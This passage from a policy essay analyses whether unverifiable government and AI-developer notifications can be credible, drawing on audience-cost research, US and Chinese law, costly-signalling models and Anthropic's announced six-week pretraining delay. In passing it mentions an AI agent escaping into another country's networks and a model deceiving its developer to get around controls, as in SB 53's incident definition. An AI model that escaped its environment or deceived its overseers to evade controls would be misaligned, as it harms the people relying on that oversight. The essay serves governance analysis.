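| "We will send forces" | Sent forces | 53% | – |
| "We will stay out" | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |

The president thus lost 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise of restraint. Levy and colleagues suggest that many participants may have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", which makes a later change of course look less like a broken promise. A government that announced a pause in AI training without an end date would benefit from the same ambiguity.

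The 12 points are the best available estimate of the domestic penalty for a broken assurance, but they are probably too high for AI. Participants did not learn how the intervention turned out, so they could not weigh a victory against the broken promise. A government that secretly kept training could point to a more capable model. A public can even welcome a broken promise, as in one of Levy and colleagues' examples. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address in March 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. By the time he approved an attack in Virginia that summer, Northern newspapers were demanding one.

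Voters who fear AI itself might react differently, since they would see a secret training run as a danger to themselves. But they would be punishing the government for that danger, and would have been angry even if it had promised nothing.

Excuses reduce the penalty further. A president who cited new information when breaking the promise to stay out was only 2 points less popular than one who had threatened to fight and did, a difference that could be chance. A president who cited new information when abandoning a threat was 14 points more popular than one who had never made it. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), 39 per cent approved of a president who dropped a threat because of new information, against 33 per cent for one who stayed out from the start, though this difference could also be chance. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 experiment, found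 that Americans of both parties punished empty threats but were more lenient when the president appealed to the national interest.

A government that resumed AI training could excuse itself by citing secret intelligence that its rival had never paused. Voters would have no way to check the claim.

A leader's average loss from a false statement is roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. In the bluffing example, the rival called the bluff 40 per cent of the time, so a 22-point penalty would mean an average loss of 8.8 points. If a falsely announced pause has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, a 12-point penalty means an average loss of only 1.2 points, or 0.2 with a good excuse. Few leaders would give up a useful AI lead to avoid so small a loss.

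The surveys may exaggerate even these small penalties, because respondents have just read two contradictory sentences about a president and can hardly miss the contradiction. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* adds that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so their answers may show little about whether they care about their country's credibility abroad.

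### What leaders and rivals did in real crises

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs outside surveys found few. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and concluded that these costs rarely mattered. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough for the public to hold them to. They warned of "grave consequences" without specifying when, where or how they would act. When they backed down, they could say that the opponent hadn't done the kind of thing they meant, or that circumstances had changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all.

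Snyder and Borghard also found that publics cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for an empty threat. In the 1956 Suez crisis, which involved a clear ultimatum, the threatener backed down and its public did not punish it.

Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, but this finding would weaken AI assurances too. If publics punish leaders for policies they dislike, a promise of restraint is credible mainly when the public already wants restraint, so a rival would learn more from opinion polls than from the promise.

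The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reached a similar conclusion after studying about a dozen crises between great powers. He argued that leaders preferred to keep their options open, and that even when they made public commitments, their opponents did not conclude that the leaders were unable to back down. The second claim matters more for notifications, because a penalty at home reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it and expects it to work.

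Slantchev replied that the two claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders have no reason to avoid public commitments that don't bind them, and if the commitments do bind, it is odd that opponents keep failing to notice. He also found evidence of audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling in a dispute with France over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage at home when it settled for less than the public expected. This is fair evidence that audiences sometimes punish leaders. But German nationalists were angry about a humiliation, and an AI promise broken to the country's advantage would not humiliate anyone at home.

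Statistical studies had seemed to support the theory because they found that democracies, whose leaders face voters, got their way more often in crises. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) showed that the databases behind these studies contained few real threats. When they used a new database containing only threats, democracies did no better than other states. Slantchev points out that this counts against a popular extension of Fearon's theory more than against the theory itself, which does not require the audience to be an electorate.

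### Audiences in China

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they can still lose their jobs. Jessica Weeks (2008) argued that many autocrats have an audience of senior party members or officers who could join together to remove them. This risk makes a leader's words more credible only if foreign governments can see it. In Weeks's statistical tests, most kinds of autocracy made threats as believable as those of democracies. The exceptions were mainly regimes in which one ruler controlled appointments and the security services, so nobody could safely organise against him.

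China's classification today is debatable. When Weeks wrote, China's leaders handed over power on a fairly regular schedule and senior colleagues constrained them. Xi Jinping has since removed the limit on presidential terms and dismissed many senior officers, which suggests that the elite audience has weakened.

The Chinese public is a second possible audience. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argued that a government can show resolve by allowing protests against a foreign country, because the protests are risky to stop and could turn against the government. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing let students demonstrate outside the American embassy. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the government prevented demonstrations. Weiss later developed the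 argument in a book. According to ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, the book also covers reassurance: by repressing protests, the government shows that it will sacrifice political support at home for cooperation.

This is the clearest case in the audience literature of a government reassuring a rival, and the reassurance hardly depended on words, because American officials could watch the police clear the streets. A government that pauses an AI project in secret offends no crowd, so it has no comparable evidence to show a rival.

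Surveys suggest that Chinese citizens care whether their government keeps its word. Li and Chen (2018) questioned 5,375 adults in China and found that empty threats and empty commitments both drew substantial disapproval, because people worried about the country's international reputation. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* complicates this result with two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes, in which people disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat but approved of vague threats that were not carried out. A government with wide control over the news can usually make a vague threat instead, or keep a broken promise from being reported.

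### Confidential messages have no audience

Neither public can punish a statement it never hears. Potter and Baum (2010) argued in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because voters otherwise cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimated audience costs country by country and also found that a free press was one of the important determinants of their size. But most proposals for AI incident channels assume that messages between the two government offices would be confidential, so even a free press could not report on them.

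The sender could publish its notifications, but then anyone could read them. Criminals could use a warning that a model can break into a certain kind of power station to choose their targets. Every competitor, not just the rival, would see the technical hints that worry sceptics. To limit these risks, the sender would probably make the public version vaguer, which would also make it harder to prove false.

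Publicity also puts pressure on the receiver. Suppose Beijing publicly announces that a Chinese AI agent has accidentally escaped into American networks. American voters and members of Congress would demand a response, and a president who believed the explanation might still find it hard to do nothing. If the warning came privately, the president could have the agent removed and wait for more evidence.

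Shuhei Kurizaki (2007) used a similar point to explain why governments make threats in private. A public threat makes it harder for the sender to back down, but it also makes conceding more humiliating for the target. As Slantchev explains, Kurizaki dropped Fearon's assumption that a threat makes conceding no harder for the target. A target may then yield to a private threat that it would have resisted in public, so the sender can gain from secrecy even though its threat is less credible without an audience.

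For AI, Kurizaki's argument supports private accident warnings, where the sender wants a calm and quick response. It gives little support to private claims to have paused training. The receiver of such a claim has no public concession to make, so privacy has little benefit and removes the audience that might punish the sender for lying.

A false confidential notification can still reach an audience later if the receiver discovers the lie and publicizes it. But the sender's public has reason to distrust an accusation from a rival government, and the sender could call it propaganda. The receiver may also prefer to keep quiet, because proof of the lie could reveal a spy or a way into the sender's networks.

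### What the law does to a developer that lies

Courts and regulators can see documents that the public cannot, so they might serve as an audience for confidential statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct attempt at this. It bars frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not lie about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Statements made reasonably and in good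 faith are exempt.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue developers for failing to submit required reports or making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

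Such fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face one. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the expected fine for a first lie is $100,000. The laws probably deter lies more by making exposure more likely than by imposing fines. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and it requires large developers to send California's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A false summary is a written record that a former employee can contradict.

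The laws also leave out much of what a rival wants to know. A company that denied having found a better training method would not be making a statement about catastrophic risk. Most contained accidents would not count as critical safety incidents in California either, because the definition generally requires death, injury or other actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The laws apply more easily to false claims about a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. If that had been false, California could have argued that the company had lied about how it manages catastrophic risk.

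American securities law carries heavier penalties. Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. For a wilful violation, a company can be fined up to $25 million and an individual can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Investors can also sue for their losses. Regulators have used securities law against false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

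These rules treat the three kinds of claim in a notification differently. "This happened" is a statement of fact, and a company that invents an event can be liable. "We will not do this" is a statement about plans, and a 1995 law gives listed companies considerable protection for such statements if they add suitable warnings. "Nothing else happened" is also a factual claim if the company says it, but a company that merely leaves an event out is usually safe. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes what the company did say misleading.

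### Lies told to a foreign government

Whether these penalties protect a foreign government depends on who sends the message and how. If an American laboratory wrote privately to a Chinese ministry, SB 53 might apply, because its ban is not limited to public statements. But California's attorney general would have to learn of the letter and want to bring a case on a rival's behalf. Securities law would probably not apply, since investors would never have seen the letter.

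If the laboratory lied to Washington and Washington passed the lie on, the laboratory would be in a much worse position, because knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. A notification based on a laboratory's signed report is therefore somewhat more believable than one written by officials, provided the receiver knows the report exists and that the government has passed it on unchanged.

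No American statute of this kind would punish the government for deceiving China. State laws on frontier models apply to developers, and a court asked to examine a secret diplomatic message would very likely defer to the president on national security. Congress could hold hearings, but members who learned that the administration had misled China about a valuable AI project might well approve of the deception.

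Chinese law also punishes some false reports to the government. Under measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within an hour and most other network operators within four hours. Operators that report late, omit facts, lie or conceal an incident face heavier punishment if serious harm results. A Chinese developer therefore has good reason to tell the Chinese government the truth about some accidents. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI, its main AI rules, exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, including a laboratory's internal models. State secrecy law would also make it dangerous for a company to contact the US government without permission, and no independent court could penalise the Chinese government for a false message.

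In both countries, then, the law mainly helps a government find out what its own laboratories have done. This makes its reports more reliable if it is honest, but does not deter it from lying.

### How companies have kept their AI pledges

Public promises by AI companies offer a milder test of the audience view, since customers, staff, journalists and investors can read them. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies, including on outside testing, model security and labels for AI-made content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of the companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies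 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models well, because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had made public. But an outsider can't distinguish undisclosed security from no security. Notably, the lowest scores were for a commitment that outsiders find especially hard to check.

Newer scores measure safety practices more broadly. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades reflect the institute's view of what companies ought to do, so a low grade doesn't mean a company broke a promise.

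In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the research team in May 2024. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Nobody outside the company could have measured the shortfall, and it became public only because insiders talked. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. Any penalty for the broken promise was too small to see, though investors may have cared about it and still thought the company worth investing in.

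At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google joined other companies in promising to be transparent about how they assessed the risks of their most advanced models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a first, short safety document. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the model stayed on sale.

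SB 53 has since turned some of these promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied this. It said that its own wording in the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

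## The costly-signal view: words count when something is given up with them

Voters, courts and regulators can punish a false notification only after someone has exposed it. A sender can instead give something up when it makes its claim, so that the receiver can judge the sacrifice as well as the words. A government might close a laboratory, hand over a deposit or let its rival catch up by two months. Such a sacrifice makes a notification believable if a sender with bad intentions would be unwilling to make the same one.

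### A cost that only one kind of sender will pay

The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart when hiring. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, and makes neither of them more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. More productive workers will spend 0.75 on education to earn 1 more, but less productive workers won't, because they would have to spend 1.5. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education.

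Both kinds of worker in this example gain equally from being thought productive, but an exploiting government probably gains more than a restrained one from being thought restrained. Suppose a rival slows down when it believes a government is restrained. The slowdown is worth 4 to a restrained government, because it makes that government safer, and 10 to an exploiting one, because it also helps that government pull ahead.

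A flat cost can't separate the two governments. If the gesture costs 3, both make it. If it costs 7, only the exploiting government does, so a receiver that took the expense as proof of good intentions would trust the wrong one. If it costs 11, neither makes it.

A delay in training can be a better signal if each week of delay hurts an exploiting government more than a restrained one. Suppose a week's delay means a loss of 0.5 for a restrained government, mostly in revenue, and a loss of 2 for an exploiting government, because it gives up part of the lead it planned to use.

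| Length of delay | Restrained government's net gain | Exploiting government's net gain | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 5 weeks | 1.5 | 0 | Restrained; exploiting is indifferent |
| 6 weeks | 1 | −2 | Restrained only |
| 8 weeks | 0 | −6 | Restrained is indifferent |
| 10 weeks | −1 | −10 | Neither |

A delay of between five and eight weeks therefore separates the two governments. The exploiting government gains 2.5 times as much as the other from being believed, but loses four times as much from each week of delay. A delay can separate them whenever the ratio of their losses is larger than the ratio of their gains.

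The result depends on how much each government loses per week of delay. If a restrained government had impatient customers and lost 1.5 a week, it would accept a delay of less than three weeks. The exploiting government would still accept five, so no length of delay would identify the restrained one.

### Reassurance through exposure to risk

Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to rivals who fear each other, first in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and then in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's theory, a reassuring gesture is costly because it leaves the sender vulnerable if the other side is hostile. The gesture has to be small enough that a government with good intentions will risk it, and large enough that one with bad intentions would rather exploit its rival straight away than make it.

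A two-step example with invented payoffs shows how narrow that range can be. At full stakes, each government gets 4 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 5, while the other gains 3 if it is a restrained government and 6 if it is an exploiting one. If they stake everything at once, a restrained government cooperates only if it thinks its rival is more than 83 per cent likely to be restrained.

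Suppose the two governments instead stake part of the total first, and continue only if both cooperate. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is restrained, the first step has to contain between 46 and 50 per cent of the stakes. With less than that, an exploiting government will cooperate in the first step so that it can exploit its rival in the second, and with more, a restrained government won't take the risk. If the chance that the rival is restrained rises to 70 per cent, the range becomes 59 to 78 per cent. In both cases, token gestures don't reassure because an exploiting government would make them too, and the same is true of fifty accurate reports of minor accidents.

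Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. He then withdrew from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been very reluctant to take these steps, and Western governments could see all of them.

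An earlier Soviet gesture did much less to reassure. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. Seismometers abroad could detect most tests, so concealment was not the main worry. The Reagan administration nevertheless dismissed the pause as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and gave up little by pausing.

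### Four ways to attach a cost to words

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) sorts costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example from CSET |
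|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Public policy statements |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time | None | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | It can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

The classification matters because a penalty for breaking a promise can change what a government does, whereas money spent up front can only reveal what kind of government it already was. A government that builds an expensive testing centre, for example, has spent the money whether or not it later breaks its promise.

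One of CSET's cases was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. But outsiders learned of the delay only afterwards, and they could not tell how much a new company with an untested product would have earned in those months. ChatGPT launched between the decision and the disclosure, which made the sacrifice look much larger than it could have when Anthropic made the decision.

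### Signals from a government that may soon dominate its rivals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the four mechanisms would still work if the sender was about to gain a decisive lead. In their scenario, the United States is on course for this lead, and a rival might start a war to prevent it. The rival's worst fear is an attack on its survival as a state, which they call trampling. The United States is either restrained or aggressive (their word for exploiting). Both types want to avoid the war, and either could trample the rival at almost no risk once it had the lead.

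For example, suppose avoiding the war is worth 20 to either type, and an aggressive government values trampling at a further 100. The four games then give the following results.

| Game | Assumption about the cost | Result | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | The sender pays now, whatever it does later | Both types pay, so the rival learns nothing | Restrained would pay up to 20, aggressive up to 120 |
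| Installment costs | The sender pays later, whatever it does | The same failure | The same limits apply to the total |
| Tying hands | The sender pays only if it tramples | Works if the penalty exceeds the gain from trampling | The penalty must exceed 100 |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays now and recovers the cost if it holds back | Works if the amount it would forfeit exceeds the gain | The deposit must exceed 100 |

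Sunk costs fail as a signal because an aggressive government gains more from a few quiet years than a restrained one does, and so will always be willing to spend more. The expense would have to be below 20 for a restrained government to accept it and above 120 to deter an aggressive one.

Tying hands and reducible costs avoid this problem because a government that never tramples its rival loses little or nothing. If the penalty is large enough, an aggressive government will hold back too, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. But Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be that large, since voters may forgive a broken promise that benefited them and a dominant state no longer needs other countries' trust.

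Two further problems make any of these costs less reliable. AI may change what the cost is worth, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A deposit equal to 5 per cent of a country's yearly income would be only 0.5 per cent if AI made the country ten times richer. Governments also change, which they call the type shift problem. Suppose a signal has convinced the rival that the present government is restrained, but the rival sees a 25 per cent chance that an aggressive one will be in power when the lead arrives. The rival can then be at most 75 per cent confident that the government with the lead will be restrained, however much the present one sacrificed.

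Patell and Guest consider reducible costs one of the more promising mechanisms. They suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore propose housing a large number of American AI chips in another country indefinitely. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. An aggressive United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as the attack. They acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this at present.

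They also discuss guarantees that would make trampling impossible instead of only discouraging it, such as AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems, and the rival would also have to be sure that no other powerful systems existed, which is another claim that "nothing else happened".

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is less certain that a decisive lead is coming. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that such a lead is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then trample others. The overall risk is 6 per cent. If the rival would start a war at anything above 5 per cent, a modest signal that lowered the chance of trampling to 20 per cent would be enough to prevent one, because the overall risk would fall to 4 per cent. If the rival were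 certain that a decisive lead was possible and that the United States would get it first, the same signal would lower the risk only from 30 to 20 per cent, still well above 5 per cent.

Some signals could also alarm the rival. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret Pentagon programmes that develop weapons with AI, but note that new rules for such weapons might make a rival think the weapons were close.

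### A sacrifice made in secret

All these calculations depend on the receiver being able to see what the sender gives up. In the delay example, a restrained government that stops training for six weeks loses 3, and gains 4 if its rival believes the announcement. Suppose an exploiting government announces the same delay but moves its training to another data centre. It loses almost nothing and gains 10. A receiver that can't tell the real delay from the false one should treat the announcement as cheap talk, even when it is true. The restrained government would then lose 3 and gain nothing, so it would have less reason to delay.

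If the exploiting government can secretly continue half of the work, it loses 1 instead of 2 each week and will hold out for ten weeks, two more than the restrained government. The delay separates the two governments only if an exploiting government could secretly continue no more than 37.5 per cent of the work.

A risk of exposure helps deter lying, but the penalty has to outweigh the expected gain from a lie that goes undetected. Suppose a government that fakes a delay gains 10 if it is believed, but loses that benefit and incurs a penalty if it is exposed. With an exposure chance of 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 90 to deter the lie. With a chance of 0.5, it has to exceed only 10.

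Miles Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argues that governments and companies should urgently look for ways to make such evidence visible. A developer is benign, in his sense, if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that the developer won't accidentally cause a catastrophe or let someone steal a model that causes one, and that its statements about its tests and its models' uses are complete and accurate. They would also need to know that it has no plans to harm others and that they would see any change of plan in time to react. This last requirement partly answers the type shift problem.

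Brundage argues that without such evidence, rivals will cut corners on safety because they assume everyone else is doing so. He accepts that the evidence is hard to provide, because the same AI system can do harmless and harmful work, and the best evidence may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. But AI needs chips that others can track, and inspectors have found ways to visit nuclear and chemical sites without exposing everything in them.

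Brundage's most distinctive proposal is an international system of rewards for people who report false claims, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays. A technician who revealed a secret data centre, or revealed that a laboratory had shown auditors the wrong model, would receive a large payment. In the example, a scheme that raised the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the necessary penalty from 90 to 10. Brundage warns that rewards could encourage people to invent reports or sell secrets, and could put whistleblowers in great danger, especially those who report on military projects. The scheme would probably work better against a company in California than against a Chinese or American military laboratory.

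He also proposes independent auditors who confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, and high-profile trials of the methods. He models the trials on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An auditor confirming a pause in AI training would have no explosion to measure and would have to prove that the training was not happening.

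### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It intended to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

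Anthropic addressed its public announcement mainly to Congress and the AI industry, not to a rival government, but it made the same kinds of claim that a notification to a rival would. It reported a decision it had already taken, promised not to start the run before January, and implied that it wasn't doing something equivalent under another name.

Anthropic announced other sacrifices at the same time, which differ in what they cost and in how much outsiders can see.

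| What Anthropic announced | What it gives up if the claim is true | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Time in the race for the next model | Very little, since the chips can do other work |
| General release of new frontier models paused until its filters against misuse improve | Sales | That no new model is on sale, but not whether one was ready |
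| More than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security and safeguards | Progress on capabilities | Some of the moves, if staff talk about them |
| A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | Speed of research | Nothing without access to internal records |

Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale, so customers could not confirm it. A later release date would not confirm the delay either, because outsiders don't know how long training and testing took.

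Readers of the forum LessWrong saw the problem within hours. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage there in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. The Americans made the same complaint about the Soviet test pause in 1985. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. A third expected Anthropic to keep its word for now, because breaking it would throw away trust for a small gain, but, as in the last-round problem from the reputation view, was less confident about the last few months before superintelligence.

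The best-placed outsiders were researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic had let them study internal data and interview staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The report came out on 5 November, before the announcement, so it could not confirm the delay. One sentence confirming that no run above a certain size had begun would help competitors very little. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to trust a Californian nonprofit that works inside the company at its invitation.

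Even if the delay is entirely real, its value as a signal depends on how much a developer that wanted to exploit its lead would lose by waiting. Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, reported him as saying that smaller-scale research was continuing and would help the company recover some of the lost time.

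In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is slightly too low. It expects a larger effect if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, with full automation of that research delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

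In the earlier example, a six-week delay separated the two kinds of sender because the exploiting one lost 2 each week, or 12 in total, which is more than the 10 it would gain from being believed. If the delay really sets it back only 2 to 3 days, it loses only about 0.6 to 0.9. A restrained developer that cares about its customers might still lose six weeks of sales from its next model, a loss of 3. The delay would then hurt the restrained developer more than the exploiting one. This comparison is crude, because the forecasters estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much of its lead Anthropic would lose. But it suggests that a pause in pretraining is a weak signal while other research continues. The 14-day wait would be a stronger signal, but it is even harder for outsiders to check.

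The announcement may not even have cost Anthropic money. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. That doesn't show that investors liked the delay, since both Constantin's article and the ABC News article appeared after the market had closed, and the rise may have had other causes. But if a reputation for safety attracts customers and investors, a company may announce a delay because it is profitable, whatever its intentions. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that this pushes competitors to adopt the same practices.

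Other developers have paused too, for reasons that are weaker evidence of their intentions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breach makes the pause easier to believe, but any developer would want to fix a fault like that, whatever its intentions. Anthropic denied that any incident caused its delay, which makes the delay better evidence of restraint if outsiders believe the denial.

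Most published criticism was about the size of the steps, not whether Anthropic was telling the truth. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog. After seeing the 14-day wait, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure. The Phoenix article reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also thought the wait was too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

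Beijing does not seem to have responded officially to the delay in the days after the announcement. Chinese media covered it calmly. A short report by 樊 (2026) for the business outlet Yicai, *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, gave the facts and noted that the Democrats had just regained control of Congress. The Phoenix article mentioned METR's missing evidence and critics who questioned whether Anthropic's actions matched its words.

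Chinese state media and officials had already reacted angrily to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published in September. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry also rejected his call for the United States to curb Chinese AI, ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government that read the first essay this way had little reason to see the delay as a gesture of goodwill.

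The second essay gave Beijing more grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it seeks to coordinate with China on safety. He also estimated that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Lifland and his colleagues favour a much larger step, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown. By contrast, Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A reader in Beijing who accepted that argument would take the delay as evidence that the Americans felt secure in their lead, but would learn little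 from it about how they would use that lead.

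## How uncheckable declarations have fared in practice and in experiments

Anthropic's delay is too recent to show whether such statements turn out to be true, but there has been more time to judge older ones. Governments have declared their biological laboratories to each other every year since 1987, and the United States and China have had a crisis line since 1998. In 2024 a Chinese AI developer published a training cost that many outsiders did not believe. Psychologists and economists have also run hundreds of experiments in which people could lie with no risk of being caught.

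### Yearly declarations about biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors to enforce the ban. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's work. A background paper for a UN conference by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the treaty's small secretariat, describes what the forms now cover. By 15 April each government is supposed to report on the previous calendar year under six headings:

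- research centres, laboratories and biodefence programmes
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
- publication of research results
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive weapons programmes
- vaccine factories

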